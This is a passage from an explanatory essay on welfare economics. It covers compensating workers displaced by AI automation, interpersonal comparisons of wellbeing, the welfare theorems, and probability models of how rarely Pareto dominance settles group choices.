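If the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal amounts, their profits reach the highest level they could have achieved by cooperating, and the laid-off workers get nothing. If it gives the revenue to those workers, each receives 30 after losing 70. The payment falls short because the tax reflects the sales that rival firms lose, which are always smaller than the income the worker loses. Paying the workers would also reduce the correct tax, since workers with more money buy more of the industry's products. To cover the full loss, the government would have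 to find money elsewhere.

If the firms get the revenue back, the tax is a Pareto improvement over untaxed automation, because both workers and owners are better off. Workers as a group keep 75.5 percent of their pre-AI income with the tax and 54.5 percent without it, not counting any share of the revenue. They still lose about a quarter of that income, so automation with the tax is not a Pareto improvement over the time before AI.

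Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor spending the revenue on a mix of payments and retraining. Payments help immediately but may weaken the incentive to look for new work, while retraining is slow and hard to run but can permanently restore earnings. They note that in past episodes, displaced workers suffered large, lasting earnings losses and on average never recovered their full income. This measure of recovery includes government transfers as well as wages from new jobs, so whatever help those workers received was too small to compensate them.

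### Losses abroad and losses other than wages

All these schemes need a government that can tax the winners and pay the losers. The engineers who gain from AI may live in California while the call center workers who lose live in Manila, where no American program will reach them. Korinek and Stiglitz raise this difficulty for trade. When one country lowers its barriers, the prices of its imports and exports change for its trading partners too, and only payments between countries could make up for their losses. If the 100 workers in the earlier example all lived abroad, a government that counted only its own residents would record a gain of $3 million and no losers.

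Money may also fail to make up for what a person has lost. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that jobs can give people meaning as well as wages, and that unless attitudes to work change, subsidizing jobs may do more for wellbeing than handing out money. In the earlier example, $20,000 fully compensates a worker only if the wage was all that mattered. The winners can afford at most $3 million, or $30,000 for each of the 100 workers. If losing the work itself is as bad for each worker as losing another $15,000, full compensation would cost $3.5 million and no Pareto improvement is possible. Some workers will need less than their old wage because they are glad of the free time. Others might refuse any sum, and one such person is enough to rule out a Pareto improvement. Subsidizing the old jobs would avoid some of these losses, but people would keep doing work that machines could do more cheaply,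 leaving a smaller gain to pay for the subsidy.

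## Comparing people's gains and losses to judge distribution

After a group compensates every loser, it must still decide how to divide the remaining gain, and the Pareto ordering does not rank the possible divisions. Many welfare economists conclude that someone has to compare people's gains and losses directly.

### Dividing 100 units of food

Suppose Ana and Ben can divide 100 units of food, and each cares only about getting more of it. Giving Ana everything, (100, 0), is Pareto optimal because nobody can feed Ben without taking food from Ana. The equal division, (50, 50), is also Pareto optimal, and so is every other division that wastes nothing.

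Suppose that sharing the food equally spoils 2 units of it, leaving Ana and Ben with (49, 49). This isn't optimal, because (50, 50) dominates it. But (49, 49) and (100, 0) are unranked, because Ben has more in the first and Ana has more in the second. In whole units, there are 101 ways to divide the food without waste, and only three of them dominate (49, 49): (49, 51), (50, 50) and (51, 49). Even (1, 1), which wastes 98 units, is unranked against (100, 0).

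The assumption of self-interest matters here because if Ana minded Ben's hunger enough to prefer (50, 50), both would prefer it and it would dominate (100, 0). Without such sympathy, the Pareto ordering never ranks a division lower because one person has everything. Sen says that a society can be Pareto optimal and still "perfectly disgusting" (quoted in Quoteslyfe's *Amartya Sen Quotes*).

The problem is just as serious in a large population. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng imagines a change that makes a few very rich and selfish people slightly richer and most other people much poorer. Someone who refuses to compare people's gains and losses cannot say whether the change raises or lowers social welfare.

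Voting is a poor substitute for comparing people's gains and losses. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on how to divide 100 units, each voting for whichever division gives them more. Ana and Ben pass (50, 50, 0). Ben and Cleo then replace it with (0, 60, 40), Ana and Cleo replace that with (45, 0, 55), and Ana and Ben go back to (50, 50, 0). Sen (1999) observes in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people divide a cake in this way. Votes also contain no direct information about how one person's wellbeing compares with another's.

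### What the two welfare theorems justify

Two theorems connect Pareto optimality with markets, and people have often read conclusions about distribution into them. Both concern *competitive equilibrium*, in which everyone buys what they like best among what they can afford, firms maximize profits, and prices make supply equal demand.

The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal. It assumes that every good has a market, that buyers and sellers are well informed and too small to influence prices, and that nobody's production or consumption directly affects anyone else, as pollution does. It also assumes that people always want a little more of something.

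The proof is short for an economy where people only trade goods they already own. Suppose another division of the same goods dominated the equilibrium. Anyone who gained would have goods that cost more than they could afford at the equilibrium prices, since otherwise they would already have bought them. Everyone else would have goods that cost at least as much as what they bought, since otherwise they could have bought those goods and had money left for more. The new shares would therefore cost more in total than the old ones. But both contain the same goods, so they must cost the same, and no such division exists.

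This argument applies whoever owns the goods at the start. For example, an economy might have 100 loaves of bread and 100 bottles of wine. Ana always spends three-quarters of her budget on bread, and Ben always spends three-quarters of his on wine.

| What they own at first | Price of a loaf | Ana after trading | Ben after trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 90 of each, Ben 10 of each | 2.33 bottles | 96.4 loaves, 75 bottles | 3.6 loaves, 25 bottles |
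| 50 of each for both | 1 bottle | 75 loaves, 25 bottles | 25 loaves, 75 bottles |

In both rows, trade makes Ana and Ben better off and leads to a Pareto optimal result. In the first row Ben is still poor, because he started with little to trade. HET Website's *The Paretian System* says that many people have misread the theorem as proof that social welfare is greatest in a competitive market economy. The theorem also does not show that a move to free competition is a Pareto improvement. Landlords lost when Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, even though free trade in grain may be efficient.

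The second welfare theorem is the converse of the first. Under similar assumptions, a government can reach any Pareto optimal allocation by making suitable lump-sum transfers and then letting people trade. The theorem also assumes that people like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes and that production has no economies of scale. In the example, a government that prefers the second row to the first can take 40 loaves and 40 bottles from Ana, give them to Ben, and let people trade at market prices instead of fixing the price of bread.

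Under the second theorem, a government can therefore treat efficiency and distribution as separate problems only if it can make lump-sum transfers. If Ana can reduce what she pays by baking less, the transfer changes how much bread there is to share. Governments seldom know enough to avoid this, as the difficulty of compensating displaced workers shows. The theorem also doesn't help decide which of the two rows is better.

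People on opposite sides of politics have used the theorems to support their views. According to a critical account on Econlib, Enrico Barone first outlined both theorems in 1908 and Oskar Lange proved them analytically in 1942. Some took the first theorem to imply that a well-planned socialist economy could come much closer to Pareto optimality than capitalism, and the second to imply that planners could choose a just society and let the market carry out their plan. These readings, like the free-market one, need a view about which distribution is best and whether a government can bring it about, and neither theorem contains one.

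### Completing the ordering with an ethical judgment

Abram Bergson proposed in 1938 that economists should state their ethical view openly, and Paul Samuelson developed the idea in 1947. A *Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function* assigns a number W to each option, so that options with higher numbers are better. If it depends only on people's wellbeing, we can write it as

W = W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ),

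where u₁ is the first person's wellbeing, u₂ the second's, and so on. If W goes up whenever one person's wellbeing goes up and nobody's goes down, the resulting ranking agrees with the Pareto ordering wherever the latter ranks two options. It also ranks every other pair, or calls the two options equally good.

Suppose all the numbers, including those in the divisions of 100 units, now measure wellbeing on a common scale. The table compares three of the many such rankings. The first adds up wellbeing. The second adds up the square roots of wellbeing, so a gain counts for more if the recipient is worse off. The third ranks options by the wellbeing of the worst-off person, then of the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on.

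| Rule | Two people | Ana, Ben and Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| Total | (100, 0) and (50, 50) tie, then (49, 49) | s, t, r, q |
| Total of square roots | (50, 50), (49, 49), (100, 0) | s, t, r, q |
| Worst-off first | (50, 50), (49, 49), (100, 0) | t, r, q, s |

All three rules rank (50, 50) above (49, 49), and both r and t above q, as the Pareto ordering requires. The first two rules rank s best, but the third ranks it worst because Cleo would have only 3. Which ranking is right is an ethical question, and more facts about Ana, Ben and Cleo would not settle it.

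Samuelson thought economists could usefully work out the consequences of a value judgment whether or not they shared it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* makes a similar point about theorems in this field, which clarify ethical values without obliging anyone to accept them. This is a sound defense of studying social welfare functions, but someone who wants to act on one still has to choose it.

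The rules also need different information. "Worst-off first" requires only comparisons of level, such as whether Cleo under s is worse off than Ana under q. The total requires comparisons of gains and losses, such as whether Ana's gain of 5 is larger than Cleo's loss of 1. Sen reports that agreed comparisons of level alone are enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not help without a way to compare these strengths between people.

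### Sen's partial comparability

Most writers before 1970 assumed either that we can compare everyone's wellbeing exactly or that we cannot compare it at all. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) argued that people often make judgments that require some comparison but not an exact one, and he developed a continuum of assumptions between the two extremes. His best-known example is the emperor Nero, who is supposed to have enjoyed the burning of Rome. We can be confident that Nero gained less than all the other Romans together lost, even if we do not know how to match units of his wellbeing with units of theirs.

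The method starts by giving each person a positive weight, which converts their own units of wellbeing into common ones. If the weights of Ana, Ben and Cleo are a, b and c, moving from q to s changes the weighted total by

5a + 5b − c.

Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all three doubles the total without changing its sign. If Ana and Ben have equal weights, s ranks above q as long as Cleo's weight is less than ten times Ana's.

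Someone who doesn't know the correct weights to put on people's gains and losses can still rule out unreasonable ones. Under partial comparability, one option ranks above another if its weighted total is larger for every set of weights that remains. If the larger total depends on which set is used, the two options stay unranked. If no positive weights are ruled out, the result is the Pareto ordering, because a large enough weight on a single loser outweighs everyone else's gains. If only one set of weights remains, the ranking is complete.

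Now suppose that Ana and Ben need not have equal weights, but that nobody's unit may count for more than R times anyone else's. The hardest case for s against q is the one in which Ana and Ben both have the lowest weight, 1, and Cleo has the highest, R. The gains are then 10 and the loss is R, so s beats q for every admissible set of weights if R is below 10. The same calculation for the other pairs fills in the ordering one step at a time:

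| Limit on R | Newly ranked | Deciding comparison | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r above q, t above q | nobody loses | 2 |
| Below 10 | s above q | 5 + 5 against R | 3 |
| Below 8 | s above r | 3 + 5 against R | 4 |
| Below 4 | s above t | 5 + 3 against 2R | 5 |
| Below 1.5 | t above r | 2 + 1 against 2R | 6 |

Narrowing the range never reverses an earlier ranking, because an option that ranks higher under every set of weights still ranks higher when some sets are removed. Someone who thinks R should be 5 and someone who thinks it should be 3 therefore disagree only about whether s and t are ranked. Both would choose s over q without needing to know the exact weights.

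The method can also distinguish between Rothbard's two changes, enslaving 1 percent of people and ending a subsidy to them, which a Pareto filter treats alike. Suppose that, in a group of 100, either change gives 99 people a gain of 1 each, while the remaining person loses 500 from enslavement but only 2 from the end of the subsidy. With R at 5, ending the subsidy is an improvement under all admissible weights, because the gains total 99 and the loss counts for at most 10 when weighted relative to them. Enslavement makes things worse under all of them, because the loss is 500 and the gains count for at most 495 when weighted relative to it.

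But the method would approve enslaving one person if more than 2,500 others each gained 1. People who think slavery is wrong no matter how many benefit will want a separate rule against it, even with a better estimate of the weights.

### When a weighted total is still indifferent to distribution

Utilitarianism compares people's gains and losses by adding up wellbeing, but it is indifferent to how the total is distributed, a weakness that Sen stressed. If someone gets less enjoyment out of income than others do, because of a disability for instance, a utilitarian would also give that person a smaller share of the income.

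Weighted totals also don't necessarily favor an equal distribution. If the numbers in (100, 0) and (50, 50) measure two people's wellbeing, the options tie under equal weights and are unranked under any range that allows unequal weights. Equal weights even rank (100, 0) above (49, 49), which is worse for both people than (50, 50), by 100 to 98.

The result is different if the numbers measure food, because a hungry person usually gains more from an extra unit than a well-fed person does. Suppose each person's wellbeing is ten times the square root of the food they have. Then (100, 0) gives Ana 100 and Ben 0, while (49, 49) gives each of them 70. If they move to the equal division, Ana loses 30 and Ben gains 70, so the move is an improvement as long as a unit of Ana's wellbeing counts for less than 2.33 times a unit of Ben's. So a rough comparison is enough to prefer a fair division that wastes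 two units of food to an efficient one that leaves Ben with nothing.

Someone who also cares about the distribution of wellbeing itself can apply Sen's method to a different uncertainty. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) allows for disagreement about how much extra importance to give the worse off. Its axioms include the strong Pareto principle and a preference for transfers from better-off to worse-off people. They lead to a ranking based on a set of functions. Each function f converts a person's wellbeing u into a value f(u), and these values are added across people. Every f increases with wellbeing, but no faster at higher levels than at lower ones, as a straight line or a square root does. One option is better than another only if its total is at least as high under every f in the set and higher under at least one.

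A group can agree that s is better than q despite large differences over inequality, unless some members give almost absolute priority to whoever is worst off. Adding up wellbeing ranks s above q, and so does adding up its square roots. Even adding up f(u) = −1/u³ ranks s higher, although it makes a small gain for someone at level 3 count for 81 times as much as the same gain for someone at level 9. With f(u) = −1/u⁴, the ratio rises to 243 and q ranks higher.

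Economists who measure inequality use a similar method. There are many indices of inequality, so they often compare Lorenz curves, which plot the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10 percent, the poorest 20 percent and so on. If two countries have the same total income and population, and each of these groups has a larger share in one country, a broad class of indices will show less inequality there. If the curves cross, which country is more unequal depends on the index.

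Cato and Fleurbaey (2023), in *Fair social quasi-orderings*, look for a middle way that does not measure wellbeing in numbers. In one of their two rankings, a new allocation is at least as good as an old one if each person's new position is at least as good as *somebody's* old position. To compare person A's new position with person B's old one when their tastes differ, they take every bundle of goods that B considers no better than B's old bundle. A's position is at least as good if A considers none of those bundles better than A's new bundle. They present this as a way to consider fairness without committing to specific comparisons between people.

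When food is the only good, their rule ranks (49, 49), and even (1, 1), above (100, 0), because in each case Ana and Ben both have more than Ben has in (100, 0). With a single good, the rule compares only what the person with the least receives, so it gives absolute priority to that person. That is a strong ethical judgment, even though the rule doesn't require measuring anyone's wellbeing.

### Who decides which weights are admissible

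A defender of the Pareto filter can reply that choosing the range of weights requires the same contested judgment. Someone who caps R at 9 approves the move from q to s, while someone who caps it at 11 does not. If Cleo belonged to the caste of Robbins's imaginary visitor, he would multiply her loss of 1 by ten, which would exactly cancel Ana's and Ben's combined gain of 10.

The reply is correct that somebody has to choose the range, but this proves less than it seems to, because some comparisons are hard to deny. Ng expects most people to agree that one person's wish to avoid being thrown into boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as another person's wish to avoid being bitten by a harmless ant. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, compares Zara, whose family is healthy and safe, with Juan, whose family is in a concentration camp. Pivato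 argues that comparisons this crude are enough to decide whether to spend money on disaster relief, or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. They would not help in choosing between two similar tax rates.

Pivato also argues that people cannot avoid comparing different minds. Someone who saves for old age, starts therapy or tries an addictive drug is choosing between future selves with different tastes and feelings. If people can judge which of these selves would be better off, they can probably make some comparisons with other people too. The analogy is imperfect, because memory connects a person with their past selves and nothing similar connects Ana with Cleo. But it counts against the view that two minds can never be compared, even in principle. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's related argument that it is hard to see how we could understand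 much about other people's feelings without comparing them with our own.

Ng tries to derive the weights by assuming that social welfare rises if at least half the people notice that they are better off and nobody notices being worse off. Suppose there are four people, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov, and consider changes just too small for each of them to notice. If two people gain this much and the other two lose this much, welfare should stay the same, because the slightest further gain for the first two would raise it and the slightest further loss for the other two would lower it. Suppose Ana and Ben gain while Cleo and Dov lose, and then Ana and Cleo gain while Ben and Dov lose. Ben and Cleo are back where they started, Ana has gained twice and Dov has lost twice, and welfare has not changed. Since the names are interchangeable, a barely noticeable change must count equally for everyone.

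This would reduce the range to a single set of weights, but the argument depends on an ethical assumption about noticeable differences. If Ana can detect smaller changes in her wellbeing than Dov can in his, there may be more steps between her best and worst lives than between his, so she would count for more. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth treated such steps as equal and called their equality "a first principle incapable of proof". Ng's assumption is easier to accept than Edgeworth's, but people who reject the conclusion can still reject the assumption.

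It is better to admit that the range is partly a value judgment. Robbins would not have objected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was still explaining as late as 1981 that he had not meant to dismiss such judgments. A Pareto filter also involves value judgments. If Rome is already burning and Nero is enjoying it, putting out the fire makes him worse off, so under the filter the Romans must let it burn. Anyone who defends that result has to explain why Nero's pleasure should block their rescue.

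A group whose members disagree about the weights can also include all their views in the range and act only on the rankings that hold under every view. Cato and Fleurbaey suggest something similar for the Better Life Index, published by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The index covers several aspects of life and lets users choose the weight of each. One country would rank above another only if it did better under every set of weights in some collection. The method is the same, although these weights apply to aspects of life rather than to people.

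But a single extreme view can undo most of the ranking. If one member thinks a unit of Cleo's wellbeing counts for as much as a million units of anyone else's, and the group accepts that view as reasonable, almost any loss to Cleo blocks a change, as it would under the Pareto filter. The group therefore has to be able to exclude some views as unreasonable. For s and q, it has to reject the claim that Cleo's loss of 1 might matter more than two gains of 5. Rejecting that claim is easier to defend than setting an exact rate for weighing her wellbeing against theirs.

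## How often Pareto dominance settles a choice

If the Pareto ordering ranked most pairs of options that groups face, people would need contested comparisons of gains and losses only in a few hard cases. How many pairs it ranks depends on the size of the group, the number of options and how closely people's interests align. The simplest models assume that people agree only by chance.

### Two options and a coin

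Suppose n people each toss a coin to decide which of two options, x and y, they prefer. All of them prefer x with probability 1/2ⁿ, and all of them prefer y with the same probability. The chance that one option dominates the other is therefore

2 × 1/2ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

The chance that one of two options Pareto-dominates the other is 50 percent for two people and about 0.2 percent for ten, halving with each further person. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula for engineering problems, where n counts objectives such as cost and safety. A proposal passes a Pareto filter only if it dominates the status quo, which is half as likely. With ten people, that happens once in 1,024 proposals.

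The model leaves out indifference, and indifference makes dominance more common. If a change affects ten residents of a city and everyone else is indifferent, the chance of dominance is the same as in a group of ten, however large the city is. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, r dominates q only because Ben and Cleo are indifferent between the two options.

### Longer lists

In a longer list, each option has more alternatives that might dominate it. In *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games*, O'Neill (1981) calculated the expected number of Pareto-optimal options when n people rank m options without ties and every ranking is equally likely.

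One can derive the answer by asking who might dominate x. A particular rival does so if all n people rank x below it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Two particular rivals both do so if everyone ranks x last of the three, which has probability 1/3ⁿ. Adding up the chances for single rivals counts some cases twice, so we subtract the pairs, add back the triples, and so on. This gives the chance that some rival dominates x. Subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by m gives the expected number of Pareto optimal options:

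E = m − C(m, 2)/2ⁿ⁻¹ + C(m, 3)/3ⁿ⁻¹ − … ± 1/mⁿ⁻¹,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k options from m. For three people and four options, E = 4 − 6/4 + 4/9 − 1/16, or about 2.9. (Ana, Ben and Cleo have three.)

| People | Chance that one of two options dominates | Optimal options out of 10 | Optimal options out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 5.1 | 29 |
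| 5 | 6% | 8.1 | 157 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 9.9 | 765 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 10.0 | 999 |

Pareto dominance is very useful when only two people are choosing. Bárány, Lee and Shubik note in *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games* that the expected number of undominated options among m is then roughly the natural logarithm of m plus 0.58, so a million options would leave only about 14. With ten people and 1,000 options, the Pareto ordering ranks only 0.2 percent of the pairs, but because each option has 999 rivals, dominance still eliminates about 235 options and leaves about 765.

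In March 2026, Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, found the group size at which even this help disappears. They treat each option as a random point in a cube with one dimension per person. There are about m² ways to pair an option with a rival, and the rival dominates with probability 1/2ⁿ, so we should expect about m²/2ⁿ cases of dominance. That number falls to one when

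n = 2 log₂ m,

which is about 20 people for a thousand options and 40 for a million.

Ilienko and Jin proved that the change at this threshold is abrupt. As the list of options gets longer, the number of dominated options grows without limit if the number of people falls further and further below the threshold, and the chance of finding any dominated option goes to zero if the number of people rises further and further above it. If the number of people stays c above the threshold, the number of dominated options approaches a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of rare events, with a mean of 1/2ᶜ. Near the threshold, almost every dominated option is dominated by only one other.

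With a million options and 50 people, the chance that any option dominates another is below one in a thousand. Adding options barely helps, since squaring the number of options only doubles the number of people above which dominance becomes unlikely. With 100 people, there would have to be about a quadrillion options before we could expect one to be dominated.

Dominance stops being much use well before the threshold. With a million options and 30 people, fewer than 1,000 options are dominated by another, so almost every option is Pareto optimal.

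Allmendinger and his coauthors found a similar pattern in artificial design problems. Each problem had 1,024 solutions, one for each combination of ten yes-or-no choices, and each choice contributed a random amount to each objective. The share of solutions that were Pareto optimal rose from under 5 percent with two objectives to about half with seven and more than 99 percent with 20.

The Pareto principle is an easy test for a voting system to pass when there are many voters, because they rarely all prefer one candidate to another. Plurality voting can fail it because it ranks candidates by first choices alone, so it can tie two candidates even when every voter prefers one to the other. In *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, Pandit and Cutrone (2023) simulated such failures. With three voters and six candidates, plurality voting failed in 63 percent of elections. With ten or more voters,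 each of the 13 systems they tested failed in less than 1 percent.

### Proposals that help almost everyone

A coin toss is a harsh model of a proposal that somebody wrote in order to do good. Suppose instead that a change hurts each person with a small probability e, independently of what happens to anyone else. With N people, the chance that it hurts nobody is

(1 − e)ᴺ.

If each of 1,000 people independently has a 99 percent chance of not being hurt by a change, the chance that it hurts none of them is only about one in 23,000. The chance that nobody loses depends on the expected number of losers, e × N, where e is each person's chance of losing and N is the number of people. If the expected number is one, the chance that nobody loses is about 37 percent. If it is three, the chance is 5 percent, and if it is ten, less than a hundredth of a percent.

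| People | Largest e for a 50% chance that nobody loses | Largest e for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

For a billion people, whether they live in one country or use the same AI system, e has to be near one in a billion. A change that hurt one person in a million would be remarkably safe by ordinary standards, but it would still hurt about 1,000 of them.

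The same arithmetic makes unanimous voting an unreliable way to find Pareto improvements. If a proposal would benefit all 100 members of a group, but each has a 1 percent chance of misjudging it and voting no, the proposal passes only 37 percent of the time. In one case simulated in *The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013), rules close to unanimity rejected Pareto improvements because one group consistently misjudged them.

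Dougherty and Edward (2004), in *The Pareto Efficiency and Expected Costs of k-Majority Rules*, asked which voting rule best implements the Pareto filter and proved that in large groups, under fairly weak conditions, unanimity and other majority requirements can perform almost equally well. This result gives only limited support to supermajority rules. If 100 people vote by tossing coins, a rule requiring 70 votes passes about one proposal in 25,000, so, like unanimity, it blocks almost everything. But if each person has a 90 percent chance of gaining, the 70-vote rule passes nearly every proposal, with ten losers on average, while unanimity passes about one in 38,000.

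### Shared and opposed interests

All the calculations so far assume that each person's gain or loss is independent of everyone else's, and the results depend mostly on that assumption. Suppose a new water supply has a 1 percent chance of hurting each resident of a city. If the only danger is contamination that would hurt everyone at once, the chance that nobody loses is 99 percent, even with a billion residents. If the danger is an additive to which exactly one resident in a hundred is allergic, the chance is zero. In both cases e is 1 percent, so we can infer very little from e alone about whether anyone will lose.

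A simple model shows how much shared interests can help. Let each person's gain from moving from y to x be the sum of a common part, which is the same for everybody, and a personal part. Draw all these numbers independently from the same bell curve, centered on zero. Everyone gains if the common part is larger than every personal loss. That makes n + 1 draws to compare, one common part and n personal losses, and each is equally likely to be the largest. So everyone gains with probability 1/(n + 1), everyone loses with the same probability, and one option dominates the other with probability

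2/(n + 1).

With shared interests, the chance is 18 percent for ten people, about 90 times the chance with independent preferences. It still falls as the group grows, reaching 0.2 percent for 1,000 people, the same as for ten people with independent preferences.

A proposal is more likely to leave nobody worse off if it includes a known common benefit. Suppose the personal parts vary as before, and the common benefit is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much those parts vary. For an even chance that nobody loses, the benefit has to be 1.5 standard deviations with ten people, 3.2 with 1,000 and only 6.1 with a billion. This is the most hopeful result for the Pareto filter in large populations, but it assumes that the personal parts follow a bell curve, which makes extreme losses very rare. If one person in a million loses a job or has a severe reaction, the proposal will fail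 even with a common benefit of six standard deviations.

Opposed interests make dominance less common. If Ana's ranking is exactly the reverse of Ben's, no option dominates any other, whatever the rest of the group thinks. But the members of a large group cannot all be strongly opposed to one another, because if Ana opposes both Ben and Cleo, then Ben and Cleo tend to agree. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 for perfect opposition to 1 for perfect agreement. In *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012) point out that if every pair among M objectives has the same correlation, that correlation cannot be lower than −1/(M − 1). With one objective per person, the limit is −0.5 for three people and about −0.11 for ten.

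Strong conflict in a large group tends to produce camps. Suppose ten people form two camps, the members of each camp have identical preferences, and the camps rank options independently. For any two options, the chance that one dominates the other is then one half, the same as with two people. How often dominance settles a choice depends more on the number of distinct interests than on the number of people.

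Verel and his coauthors generated artificial problems with different correlations between the objectives, and the number of Pareto optimal solutions varied with the correlation by several orders of magnitude. *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) uses the same kind of problem to count solutions that no neighbor dominates, where a neighbor differs in a single yes-or-no choice. With two objectives and 262,144 solutions, an average of 82,093 solutions met this condition at a correlation of −0.9, and 672 did at 0.9.

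### Agreement in real rankings

Real preferences are seldom independent, since some films are more popular than others and few people like every dish equally. *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2016) compared O'Neill's formula with people's actual preferences. The data covered sushi, university courses, books, films, parties, holidays and conference planning, and the researchers formed random groups of up to nine people.

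In six of the seven domains, the share of options that were Pareto optimal rose more slowly with group size than the formula predicts, because people shared tastes. Among the sushi eaters, for example, fatty tuna was popular and cucumber rolls were not. The exception was the conference, where the preferences came from academics who had no particular event in mind and some of the speakers were fictional.

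The share still rose as groups grew. Sanchez-Anguix and his coauthors prove that if nobody is indifferent, an option that is Pareto optimal for some members of a group is also Pareto optimal for the whole group, so new members can add optimal options but never remove any. In groups of nine choosing from the longer lists, only about 30 percent of the options that were optimal for the whole group were also optimal for a subgroup of five.

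Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, give a more direct measure. They use "election" for any collection of rankings, including sports results and music charts. They drew 500 samples from each dataset, each with 30 rankings of 15 items, and counted how many of the 105 pairs of items were in the same order in all 30 rankings.

| What the rankings compare | Where each ranking comes from | Share of pairs with full agreement |
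|---|---|---|
| Fighters | one week's official list | 89% |
| Songs in one country | one day's chart | 74% |
| College football teams | one media outlet's list | 52% |
| Songs in different countries | one country's chart | 14% |
| Tour de France riders | one stage of the race | 8% |
| Countries | one indicator of happiness | 0.3% |
| Cities | one indicator of quality of life | 0.07% |

Thirty independent rankings would agree on one pair in 537 million, so all of these figures except the one for cities are far above chance. Boehmer and Schaar had only 12 indicators for cities, so the samples contained many repeats, and 12 independent rankings would agree on 0.05 percent of pairs. One reason the figure for cities is low is that the indicators conflict. Big cities, for example, tend to have more healthcare facilities but also more pollution.

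This is good evidence that correlation matters but weak evidence about how often citizens agree, because almost none of the rankings record what individual people want. Last week's list of fighters influences this week's, and the media outlets are all trying to judge which team is stronger, which is a factual question. People who argue about a tax, by contrast, often agree about who would pay it and disagree about the tax because some of them would pay and others wouldn't.

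### Proposals that people design to win agreement

Suppose a group votes on one random proposal a day, each member votes by tossing a coin, and a proposal passes only if the vote is unanimous. Ten people would wait almost three years on average for a proposal to pass, and 20 people almost 2,900 years. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* similarly finds, in a model with randomly generated proposals, that unanimity causes excessive delay in large committees.

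People don't usually wait, of course. They change a proposal until others will accept it, or combine it with something else. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, study groups that can trade votes on several projects. One of their examples, with Ana, Ben and Cleo as the voters, has these gains and losses:

| Project | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
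|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | −2 | −1 |
| C | −4 | 4 | 3 |
| B and C together | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each project hurts somebody, so a Pareto filter applied to them one at a time rejects all three. But B and C together benefit everyone. This improvement would not show up in any model that tests one random project at a time.

The number of possible packages grows very quickly. If gains and losses are independent, and equally likely to be positive or negative, a package benefits all n people with probability 1/2ⁿ, just as a single project does. With L projects there are 2ᴸ − 1 packages, so the expected number that benefit everyone is

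(2ᴸ − 1)/2ⁿ.

Ten people with 20 projects should expect only 0.02 single projects that benefit everyone, but about 1,000 packages of projects that do. The actual number of packages varies around this average because packages that share projects tend to succeed or fail together. This weakens the argument that accepting only Pareto improvements must lead to paralysis. A small group with many unrelated matters to decide may have plenty of Pareto improvements to choose from.

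Somebody still has to find them, and 20 projects can be combined into over a million packages. Charroin and Vanberg ran simulations with three or five voters and up to 18 projects, and limited each deal to six projects. Majority rule gave people better results on average than unanimity without deals, but unanimity did better with deals and enough projects, because under majority rule two people can trade votes at a third person's expense. In the example, Ana and Cleo could agree to pass A and B as well as C, which would leave Ben at −2 instead of 4.

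Charroin and Vanberg also tested real people, in groups of three with three projects. The groups made some of the available deals and missed others. They were less likely to reach deals that involved all three voters or all three projects than trades between two people. Passing B and C together needs all three voters, so it is one of the harder deals even in the smallest possible case. A million people would need about a million unrelated projects to expect even one package that benefits everyone, and no one could search through that many combinations.

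*An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule* (Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues, 2014) also suggests that requiring everyone's agreement does not reliably lead to a Pareto optimal result. Groups voted on proposals that varied in two dimensions. Those using majority rule reached a Pareto optimal option sooner than those using unanimity rule, and were more likely to end with one. But a Pareto optimal result may still leave some people worse off than before, which unanimity is meant to prevent.

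Design cannot help if every project only moves money between people who care about nothing else, as when Ana and Ben divided 100 units of food. The coin-toss model's 25 percent chance that one of two options dominates the other for three people is then too high. The model may also overestimate the chance of dominance in groups that have made decisions together for years. They have probably already adopted the changes that were easy to agree on, so their remaining proposals are more likely to hurt someone than randomly chosen ones.

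## How the starting point and the order of steps fix the result

A Pareto filter favors whichever option the group already has, because it keeps that option whenever a pair is unranked. With ten people whose preferences are independent, 1,022 of every 1,024 pairs are unranked. Nobody ever loses under this rule, and it may look neutral because it favors no person over any other.

### The same options from five starting points

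Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo discover a fifth option, u = (5, 9, 9). It dominates q and t. It is unranked against r and s, because Ana has less under u than under either.

| The group starts at | The filter allows | The filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| q = (4, 4, 4) | r, t, u | s |
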